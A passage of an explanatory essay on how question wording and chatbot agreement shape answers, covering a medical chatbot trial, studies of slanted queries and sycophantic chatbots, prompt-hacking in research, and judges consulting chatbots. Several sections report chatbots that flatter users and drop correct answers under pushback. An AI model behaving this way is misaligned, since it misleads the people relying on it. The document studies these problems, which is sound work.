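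People with a chatbot did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that it did so in a little under half of its answers. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The fall from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more. The course of action is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. On that measure, the models alone averaged 56%, about 13 points more than the participants, and the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically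 significant.

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, whereas the models identified one 95% of the time when they had the whole case. In at least 34% of all cases, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer.

Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants reported. Choosing among the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants did only slightly better than chance.

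### What users leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

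Two people given the scenario about a bleed around the brain sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a well-known warning sign of such a bleed. The researchers present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but the missing detail may explain the difference. Random variation may also explain it, since this was one conversation with each user.

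The word "suddenly" is part of the case rather than a cue, but it takes some medical knowledge to see that it belongs in the message. A doctor who shortened this scenario to three lines would keep the sudden onset and drop the patient's degree course. Choosing those details is already part of the diagnosis, which the model completes if it names the right condition. Results from expert prompts are therefore weak evidence of what patients will get from the same model.

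The models also received the irrelevant details, so their 95% score does not depend on this kind of editing. The score is good evidence that the models had the medical knowledge, and the participants' poor results don't count against that.

Some participants supplied unhelpful cues. Several relied on closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the replies they could get. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". A more careful participant apparently held back some information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. A user can do this without knowing the correct answer, and the chatbot cannot pass the check by repeating what the user has said.

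Replacing the participants with a language model gave misleading results. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57%. Across the ten scenarios, its scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores, and its scores for choosing what to do were only weakly related to theirs. This is a reason for caution about studies in which a model plays the user, including the 25-turn arguments in SPINE.

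The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on complete cases would not show that they are. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored under 20%. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone who actually had the headache might describe it better, or be too distressed to describe it well.

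### Questions that lean towards an answer

Users who already hold an opinion may build it into the question. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) investigated this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, then wrote a search term to learn more about each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

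Most search terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. On every topic, people's beliefs correlated weakly with the direction of their terms (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most of the leaning was probably unintentional.

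Leung and Urminsky tested whether a slanted query changes a person's beliefs. They randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", so prior beliefs should have been similar in both groups. Afterwards, the groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of the query, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view.

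The replies came from GPT-3.5, and few people would type such a bare statement into a current chatbot. But even people with no opinion and no preferred answer would, on average, have come away with different beliefs depending on which of the two wordings they happened to pick.

In a small study of 130 people using Google, half made a second search of their own choosing, but their final beliefs were at least as close to their original ones as those of people who searched once. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite search worked better. When people did this before searching, the gap between those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks fell by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

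Leung and Urminsky also built two chatbots on top of ChatGPT and had 793 people ask them about age and mental ability in their own words. They gave one chatbot hidden instructions to provide the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other hidden instructions to provide a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words. People who received the broader answers then had a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40. They rated their answers as just as useful and relevant as the other group rated theirs.

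This shows that an operator can change users' conclusions without editing their questions. The study had no correct answer to compare users' beliefs with, so it didn't measure whether the broader answers made people more accurate. The reported result is also a shift in the average belief, which doesn't establish that people with opposite beliefs moved closer together. When a question has a well-established answer, instructions to cover several perspectives could make a chatbot give too much space to a wrong answer.

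Conversing with a chatbot may encourage people to ask questions that favour their existing views. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a contested topic, such as student debt relief, before writing a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. The researchers counted the queries that favoured each participant's existing view and subtracted those that favoured the other side.

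The difference was 1.5% of queries with the search engine and about 15% with the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot cited its sources. Participants made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot figure amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. One participant asked the chatbot whether greedy colleges weren't the real problem, a question few people would type into a search engine. The chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of the search-engine group, which suggests that the chatbot's balanced replies offset some of the bias in their queries.

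In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the chatbot express an opinion. When it agreed with the participant, the difference rose to 43% of queries, or about one and a half queries per person. When it disagreed, the difference was 12%, about the same as for the neutral chatbot. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the comparison with it was not fully randomised, but the gap between the agreeing and opposing chatbots is just as large. People therefore ask an agreeing chatbot more questions that invite agreement, and they may take the resulting run of similar answers as confirmation.

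### Whether users notice agreement

A chatbot's agreement can be convincing even when a task has a definite answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of those working with an ordinary GPT model, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted it.

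This happened because the chatbot tended to choose examples that fitted the user's guess. Suppose the sequences have three numbers between 1 and 100, the true rule is "even numbers", and a user guesses "even numbers going up by two". There are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, and 48 of them go up by two each time. If 8, 10, 12 were a random example, it would favour the user's guess over the true rule by about 2,600 to 1. But a chatbot that picks examples to suit the guess would offer 8, 10, 12 under either rule, so the example doesn't help the user tell which rule is true. Unless users realise how the chatbot chose the examples, they can reason correctly from each one and still become confident in the wrong rule.

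Many users don't seem to notice when a chatbot is biased in their favour. In the opinionated-chatbot experiment, participants rated the system's bias on a scale where 3 was neutral and higher scores meant bias in their favour. The opposing chatbot scored 2.64, clearly different from the neutral chatbot's 3.05. The agreeing chatbot scored 3.28, not significantly different from 3. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports a starker contrast from three experiments with 3,285 people, who viewed agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

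People seeking personal advice also fail to notice when a chatbot's instructions have determined its answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, people with the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people with the disagreeing version. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint adds that participants described the two versions as objective about equally often, even though the instructions had set each version's verdict before the conversation began.

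In another of the experiments, participants read the same reply, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the preference for the agreeing version may be a dislike of being criticized. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

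Chatbot users can also blame their own prompts for problems caused by a chatbot's tendency to agree. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested 24 novices on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one more agreeable than the other, and 12 noticed no difference. One participant who did worse with the more agreeable chatbot blamed their own irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Someone who draws that conclusion will probably reword the question, although asking what is wrong with their idea would be more useful.

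Other evidence suggests that people can detect agreement, at least when researchers ask about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions to help confirm that its agreeing and neutral chatbots behaved as intended. But people can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without suspecting that it would have agreed with anything. If they are confident that they are right, they can assume that is why it agreed.

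Some users do become suspicious of chatbots' answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which people complained that ChatGPT would endorse any position, which left them unsure which replies to believe. These discussions cannot show how common the suspicion is, because people who never noticed the problem would have had no reason to join them.

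The newest experiment, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), compares agreeable chatbots with a current model's ordinary behaviour. It used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions: one told to put accuracy first, a default version, a mildly agreeable version and one told to agree even at the expense of the facts. The researchers first tested each version on questions with known answers, arguing against its replies. Under this pressure, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the default and 9% for the version told to agree at the expense of the facts.

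About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. Their ratings of the default and the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The tasks also gave participants few chances to catch a factual error. But people evidently don't see the default as much better than a version that abandons nearly all its right answers under pressure, so user ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot would keep its answer when a user objects.

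### Test personas and records of real use

In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness published an audit in which testers posed as different kinds of user and asked publicly available chatbots about climate change. The answers varied with what the supposed users had said about themselves. Changing the tone or examples to suit the user may be reasonable, but changing the stated facts is an error because climate science has well-established answers.

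The Global Witness audit used small samples, which makes it hard to tell the effect of the persona from chance. Suppose a chatbot gives a misleading answer 20% of the time, whoever is asking. If an auditor asks a question once as a climate sceptic and once as someone who accepts the science, there is a 16% chance that only the sceptic gets a misleading answer. With ten such questions, there is an 83% chance that this happens at least once, even though the persona has no effect. Global Witness also campaigns on climate change, so it had a reason to look for striking cases. Its examples may still be real, but this makes it more important to know how many attempts it took to find them.

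Larger tests support the general finding. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark of opinions about language research, the default GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% when it was told to put accuracy first. An audit could combine the strengths of both approaches by asking a deployed chatbot each question many times under each persona, including one that reveals nothing about the user.

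Audits and experiments don't measure how often people reword a question or challenge an answer in everyday use. Sharma and colleagues' participants averaged 3.4 to 3.7 queries, but the instructions required at least three. Search records come closer to ordinary behaviour. Leung and Urminsky found that 26% of 73 common Google searches about caffeine leaned towards benefits or risks. Their data are totals for separate search terms, so they don't show what anyone typed next.

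Logs of whole chatbot conversations could supply the missing counts of rewordings and challenges, but they would still be difficult to interpret. If a user writes "Are you sure?" and then stops after the second answer, the log doesn't record whether the user knew the right answer, preferred the new one or gave up. Researchers could find out by asking users what they believe before the first message and again after each reply, then checking the final answers against a key that the users never see.

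## Research findings and court opinions that depended on the prompt

A researcher or judge who rewords a question until a chatbot agrees can mislead the people who rely on the answer, because they usually see only the last prompt. Social scientists now use language models to label thousands of texts and to stand in for survey respondents, and some American judges have asked chatbots what disputed words mean.

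### From p-hacking to prompt-hacking

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A researcher who tries several reasonable analyses and reports only a significant one is p-hacking. With 20 independent analyses of data that contain no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant.

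*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. The lab reported that larger plates made people overeat and that cartoon stickers got children to eat more apples, but it had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

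Prompt-hacking is the same practice, except that researchers adjust the prompt instead of the statistical analysis. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call one form of it PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Researchers can do this unintentionally, because those who expect a certain result tend to blame the prompt when they don't get it and stop adjusting the prompt when they do, as Sabeti did with the hard-drive question.

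Kosch and Feger want researchers to record every prompt they try and to preregister their prompts, which means committing to them publicly before seeing the results. For most data analysis, they advise "just don't do it". Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment, and that advice goes further than the analogy with p-hacking supports, since p-hacking has not led scientists to give up statistics. Kosch and Feger reply that statistical tools are neutral and that others can expose their misuse by repeating the analysis, whereas a model has its own biases and its answers vary. Thomas and colleagues see nearly the opposite danger, that a hacked finding can look reproducible because rerunning the chosen prompt on the same model may well give the same result.

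### Published studies with new labels

In 2025 researchers measured how much the prompt matters by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. In one task, a model reads sentences from British party manifestos and labels each as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher can then test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The team tested 2,361 such hypotheses, first with human labels and then with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusion changed. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

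Each pairing of a model with a prompt is a configuration. The team measures the risk in honest use as the average rate of wrong conclusions over all the configurations, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen. They measure the feasibility of getting a particular wrong conclusion on purpose as the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives that conclusion.

| Wrong conclusion | Feasible with some configuration | Average risk with GPT-4o |
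|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where human labels show none | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Missing a difference that human labels show | 98.1% | 31.7% |
| Finding a significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of leading to a wrong conclusion among the 18 models, at about 31%. This is the average of its risk for hypotheses without a real difference (26.3%) and for those with one (36.0%). The smallest models had an overall risk of about 50%, close to the 53% that random labels would give.

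Choosing only among the seven best models, which a reviewer might consider good practice, could still produce false positives for 69.7% of hypotheses and miss differences for 68.1%.

At least one configuration found the difference, in the right direction, for 96.2% of the hypotheses where it was real. Some configuration also found a difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. Learning that some prompt and model support a finding is therefore even weaker evidence than a right answer from a model that had the hint about 1932. A result from one configuration chosen in advance is stronger evidence. With GPT-4o, a significant difference was about 2.6 times as likely when the human labels showed one as when they did not.

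High accuracy doesn't prevent false findings. Suppose two groups of 1,000 posts each contain 200 hostile ones. A model wrongly labels another 20 posts as hostile in the first group and 60 in the second, because it misreads the second group's slang. It labels 96% of the posts correctly, but it reports 220 hostile posts in the first group and 260 in the second, a statistically significant difference (p-value about 0.04). Random mistakes would have fallen about equally on both groups. In the replication, random labels produced false positives for only 8% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, less than a third of GPT-4o's rate.

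### A small average effect and a large choice

The replication team also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Including solved examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and giving detailed instructions accounted for 0.01%. The task and how close the result was to the significance threshold accounted for far more. The small effect of these prompt features seems hard to reconcile with how easy deliberate prompt-hacking is.

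The two findings are compatible because a prompt can matter a great deal for one hypothesis and hardly at all on average. Suppose two prompts each give a wrong conclusion for 30 of 100 hypotheses, but never for the same ones. Their error rates are equal, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance in errors. But a researcher who can choose between the prompts after seeing the results can reach a wrong conclusion for 60 of the 100. In the Wharton test, the choice between "Please" and "I order you" also mattered for individual questions but hardly at all on average.

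The variance figures also cover only two broad features of prompts, not each individual wording, and all the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation in errors. Labelling accuracy, a separate predictor, probably captured part of a prompt's effect. The feasibility figures combine the choice of prompt with the choice of model, so they don't show how much rewording alone could change the results from a single model.

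Some of the errors are less serious than they sound, because the team counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the human and model labels fell on different sides of the 0.05 threshold, even if the p-values were 0.04 and 0.06. False positives were most common near the threshold, where the risk approached 70%, but errors remained frequent well away from it. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average. The models are also old by now, so the study cannot show how today's strongest models would do. Larger models did better in the replication, though the gains shrank with size.

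### The same answer ten times

Researchers worried about random variation may run the same prompt several times and take agreement as a good sign. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested this with a genetics task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply stated rules to select genes from a table of statistics on how much each gene's activity differed between two conditions. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and used a standard statistical program to produce the reference answers.

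The models gave nearly identical answers each time. Riasat then compared two similar prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. She measured the overlap by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Model | Overlap between the two prompts' lists | Shared genes, if both lists have 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

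A researcher who used only one of the prompts with Gemini would have repeatedly seen the same list, with no sign that the other prompt would replace 17 of the 20 genes. However, one prompt put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so Gemini may partly have been following its instructions. Even so, if a biologist hadn't decided which of the two mattered more, the choice of genes would still have depended on how the prompt happened to be worded.

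Claude's perfect overlap is not evidence of quality either. In the simplest task, listing every gene below a stated threshold, the other two models matched the reference exactly, while Claude's answer shared no genes with it. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Such a complete failure on an easy task suggests that the model may not have been reading the table properly. Repeating the runs could not have exposed the problem, because the errors were as stable as the right answers, but checking each name against the table would have. The study used a single dataset, and an ordinary program can do the whole task without a language model.

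### Simulated survey respondents

A model's answers are harder to check when it plays the part of a person than when it labels texts, because labels can be compared with the texts. Researchers create "silicon samples" by giving a model a description of a respondent, such as a 45-year-old woman with a degree, and asking it to fill in a questionnaire as that person would. They must choose a model, a temperature, how much to say about the person and whether to ask the questions together or one by one.

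Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 252 combinations of these choices to simulate 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires. One measured how strongly they believed that people generally get what they deserve, and the other measured their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated people it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the combination. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive link, a negative link or none.

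The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0, zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher who didn't know the human result would have no reason to prefer temperature 1 to 0.5.

Some of this spread is chance, because with a sample of only 85 people, sampling error alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among the combinations that used temperature 0, the standard deviation was 0.37, so most of the spread came from the researcher's choices. The average over all the combinations was 0.21, fairly close to the human figure, which is another reason to report many configurations instead of one, though a single case doesn't show that the average is generally right.

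Cummins then re-examined a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to predict Americans' answers in a 2016 election survey. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of answers, such as party and church attendance, were associated in the real and simulated data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the exercise on 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations, of which 53 gave enough usable answers. The correlations ran from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so the original study's success can't be assumed for another reasonable set-up. The spread doesn't suggest that Argyle and colleagues hacked their result, since they used a different model and reported a figure well inside the range.

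Even within Cummins's work, success on one task was a poor guide to success on another. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full background information was the best configuration for the election survey, but it ranked in the bottom third for the link between the two questionnaires.

One remedy is to choose the configuration on half of the human data and test it on the other half, as with held-out questions. With the 85 people, the configuration that matched the first half almost perfectly gave a correlation of −0.02 in the second half, where the true figure was 0.36. With the 500 survey respondents, the chosen configuration did almost as well on the second half (0.80) as on the first (0.88). So the method seems to need a fairly large human sample, and Cummins asks why researchers who have to collect one shouldn't simply study those people.

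### Registering a prompt for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration protects ordinary experiments because the data don't exist when the researchers commit to an analysis. It protects research with language models less well, since researchers can privately try many prompts on a released model and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their prompt for a model that hasn't been released yet.

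The researchers first use current models to settle their procedure. They then publish the prompt, the settings, the statistical test, the rules for unusable replies and precise criteria for which future models count. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered procedure on it and report the result. They cannot have tuned the prompt to this model, because they had no access to it when they wrote the prompt.

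To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks where any finding would be false. One used 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so they took the true share written by AI to be 0%. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets between the two days, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time.

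Thomas and colleagues imagined a dishonest researcher who wants to show that many reviews come from AI, or that a diet programme works, and who can choose from 11 configurations. One configuration tells the model that polished wording may be evidence of AI, and another has it judge ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day as lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

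Across 20 models from four companies, 17 of 23 hacks on the review task failed on the next model (73.9%), as did 32 of 44 on the diet task (72.7%). Following its own advice, the team registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok.

These rates are harder to interpret because a configuration needed only 53% to count as a hack. With 100 pairs and no real effect, about three in ten configurations would reach that by chance. Only two of the 184 usable results on the diet task reached 59%, the threshold for significance. About 24% of the 184 reached 53%, so a configuration picked at random would have failed 76% of the time. The hacks failed on the next model almost as often, 73% of the time, so most of them were probably luck.

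In the review task, 12% of all results met the threshold, but 26% of the hacks worked again on the next model. Luck alone doesn't explain this, since a configuration that misled one model was about twice as likely as usual to mislead the next. The protocol offers less protection against a prompt that biases most models in the same direction.

Even so, much p-hacking exploits luck, and the protocol removes that luck with few drawbacks. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. When Thomas and colleagues altered the diet data to contain a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The hacks also failed at least 60% of the time when the imagined researcher registered the most promising configuration, and at least half the time when the eligible models all came from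 one company, though some of those groups were very small.

Using a newer model would not have been enough. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search would have found one that worked. A researcher determined to cheat could also register many prompts and publish only the one that works. Registries can make this harder by blocking near-duplicates and eventually making registrations public. The experiment covered only two-way choices on 100 items each, so the rates may differ for other kinds of research.

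### What a few human labels add

A new model can still be wrong in the same way as the old ones. To find out, someone has to compare its labels with the truth, and a small random sample labelled by people is often enough for a useful check.

In the example of the hostile posts, suppose people label 100 random posts from each group and find that the model overcounts by about 2 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other. Subtracting these errors from the model's 22% and 26% gives 20% for both, and the false difference disappears. But the correction is uncertain by nearly 3 points because it rests on so few posts, so a real difference of 4 points would often go unnoticed.

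The 2025 replication found this trade-off on a large scale. Simply mixing human labels with a model's left false positives at 30% to 38%. A statistical correction of the kind just described brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrected analyses missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average and reduced the overall risk to about 20%. Human labels are not perfect, and the replication made them look better than usual by dropping texts on which people disagreed. Still, they give researchers something to check the model's answers against, which most chatbot users lack.

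### Judges who asked chatbots

American court cases often depend on the ordinary meaning of a word, which is how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Judges have traditionally relied on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, has twice tried chatbots as well.

The first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), concerned James Snell, a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. According to Judge Branch's opinion, Snell was sued after an injury on the trampoline, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping, so the two sides argued about whether this work counted.

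Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and got a broad definition that included adding features to improve the look or use of a yard. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and it answered yes, as did Google's Bard. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* reports that Newsom and a clerk tried the chatbots together and that he concluded that such models "have promise". He published the questions and answers in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The text of EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) is more cautious than its headline and reports that Newsom urges other judges only to consider whether chatbots might help.

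According to Colorado Lawyer (2026), Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. The chatbots' answer could not have helped him. It also contradicted Newsom's first impression from photographs, which was that the trampoline was not landscaping. For both reasons, *Snell* is a poor example of a judge looking for the answer he wanted.

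In *United States v. Deleon*, later in 2024, the court considered whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them, which can lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each, and attached all 30 answers to his concurrence. The answers differed in length and wording but agreed in substance. The court's earlier decisions settled the case, so the answers again did not affect the outcome.

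Repeating the question was an improvement on *Snell*, and publishing every answer ruled out hidden selection among them. But all 30 answers came from one wording, so they show only how much the answers vary by chance and not the effect of rewording the question. Gemini's gene lists were also stable until the prompt changed.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals overturned a conviction for cruelty to a dog left in a hot car because the majority found too little evidence of harm. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, used ChatGPT to test what counts as common knowledge. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), he asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. The answer was a firm yes. When he described an earlier case to ChatGPT, in which a dog had been left outside in the cold, the answer amounted to "it depends".

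The second question served as a rough control, since it showed that ChatGPT didn't classify every such situation as harmful. But a chatbot's ability to answer a question doesn't make the answer common knowledge. The same model could probably have explained differential gene expression, which few jurors could do.

### The case for asking, and what rewording does to it

Newsom mainly argues that language models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. They are also cheap and answer in seconds, while a proper survey takes hundreds of people. And they can be more transparent, because anyone can rerun a published prompt, which isn't possible with a judge's intuition. A judge who consults several dictionaries can also choose the most convenient definition without mentioning the others.

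This defence leaves out an advantage of dictionaries, which is that their editors wrote the definitions before the dispute began and for other purposes. A judge or lawyer writes the prompt with the case in mind, and can choose from far more prompts than there are dictionaries.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of how much this choice matters. Waldon and colleagues set out to reverse the model's judgment by subtly changing Newsom's two questions, and found it easy. Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the verdict often depended on the paraphrase. In the terms of the 2025 replication, Waldon and colleagues tested feasibility, while Choi's result is closer to the risk that an honest judge runs.

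Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes. In one, the model has to say whether a driver's policy that covers "car accessories" covers a damaged GPS device. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", "do you agree that he is covered" and "do you disagree that he is not covered". The model gave the same verdict all nine times in 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

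This number overstates the problem for a judge. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when given lettered options, would split five to four on every dispute, because "yes" means "covered" in some versions and "not covered" in others. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four on 129 of the 138, so it may have been doing little more than repeating one answer. A judge would also be unlikely to ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that someone is not covered, a question that confuses people too. Even after the researchers removed the four most troublesome versions, they found full agreement for only a third of the combinations.

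GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was much more consistent. It gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 disputes, but to at least seven of them in 125. Asking once would therefore usually have produced its majority answer. A lawyer who tried all nine wordings, however, could have found support for either side in 133 disputes, a practice Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

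Consistency matters less than agreement with ordinary people's judgments. More than 1,300 native speakers had judged the same disputes, which gives researchers a rough benchmark. With the plain yes-or-no question and the most favourable cut-off, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one case, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did.

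Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. In a separate study of real cases, Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions, and argued that models can track ordinary opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of uncertainty. Both points are reasonable. If judges' intuitions match ordinary people's no better than a model's answers do, an imperfect second opinion could help, but it would not justify setting the other evidence aside.

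Most of the models in these tests are old or had little post-training. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording, though it still did not match people's judgments well. If that holds for current models, prompt shopping will become harder, but wrong verdicts will also look more dependable because they will vary less with the wording.

A court that wants to use a chatbot could ask each side to propose a wording before anyone runs one, then put both wordings to several models and publish every answer. Any disagreement among the answers would be informative. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is only one. In insurance cases, courts generally read an ambiguous term in the policyholder's favour, so two wordings that produced opposite answers about the trampoline might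 have been more useful to the judges than 30 matching definitions.
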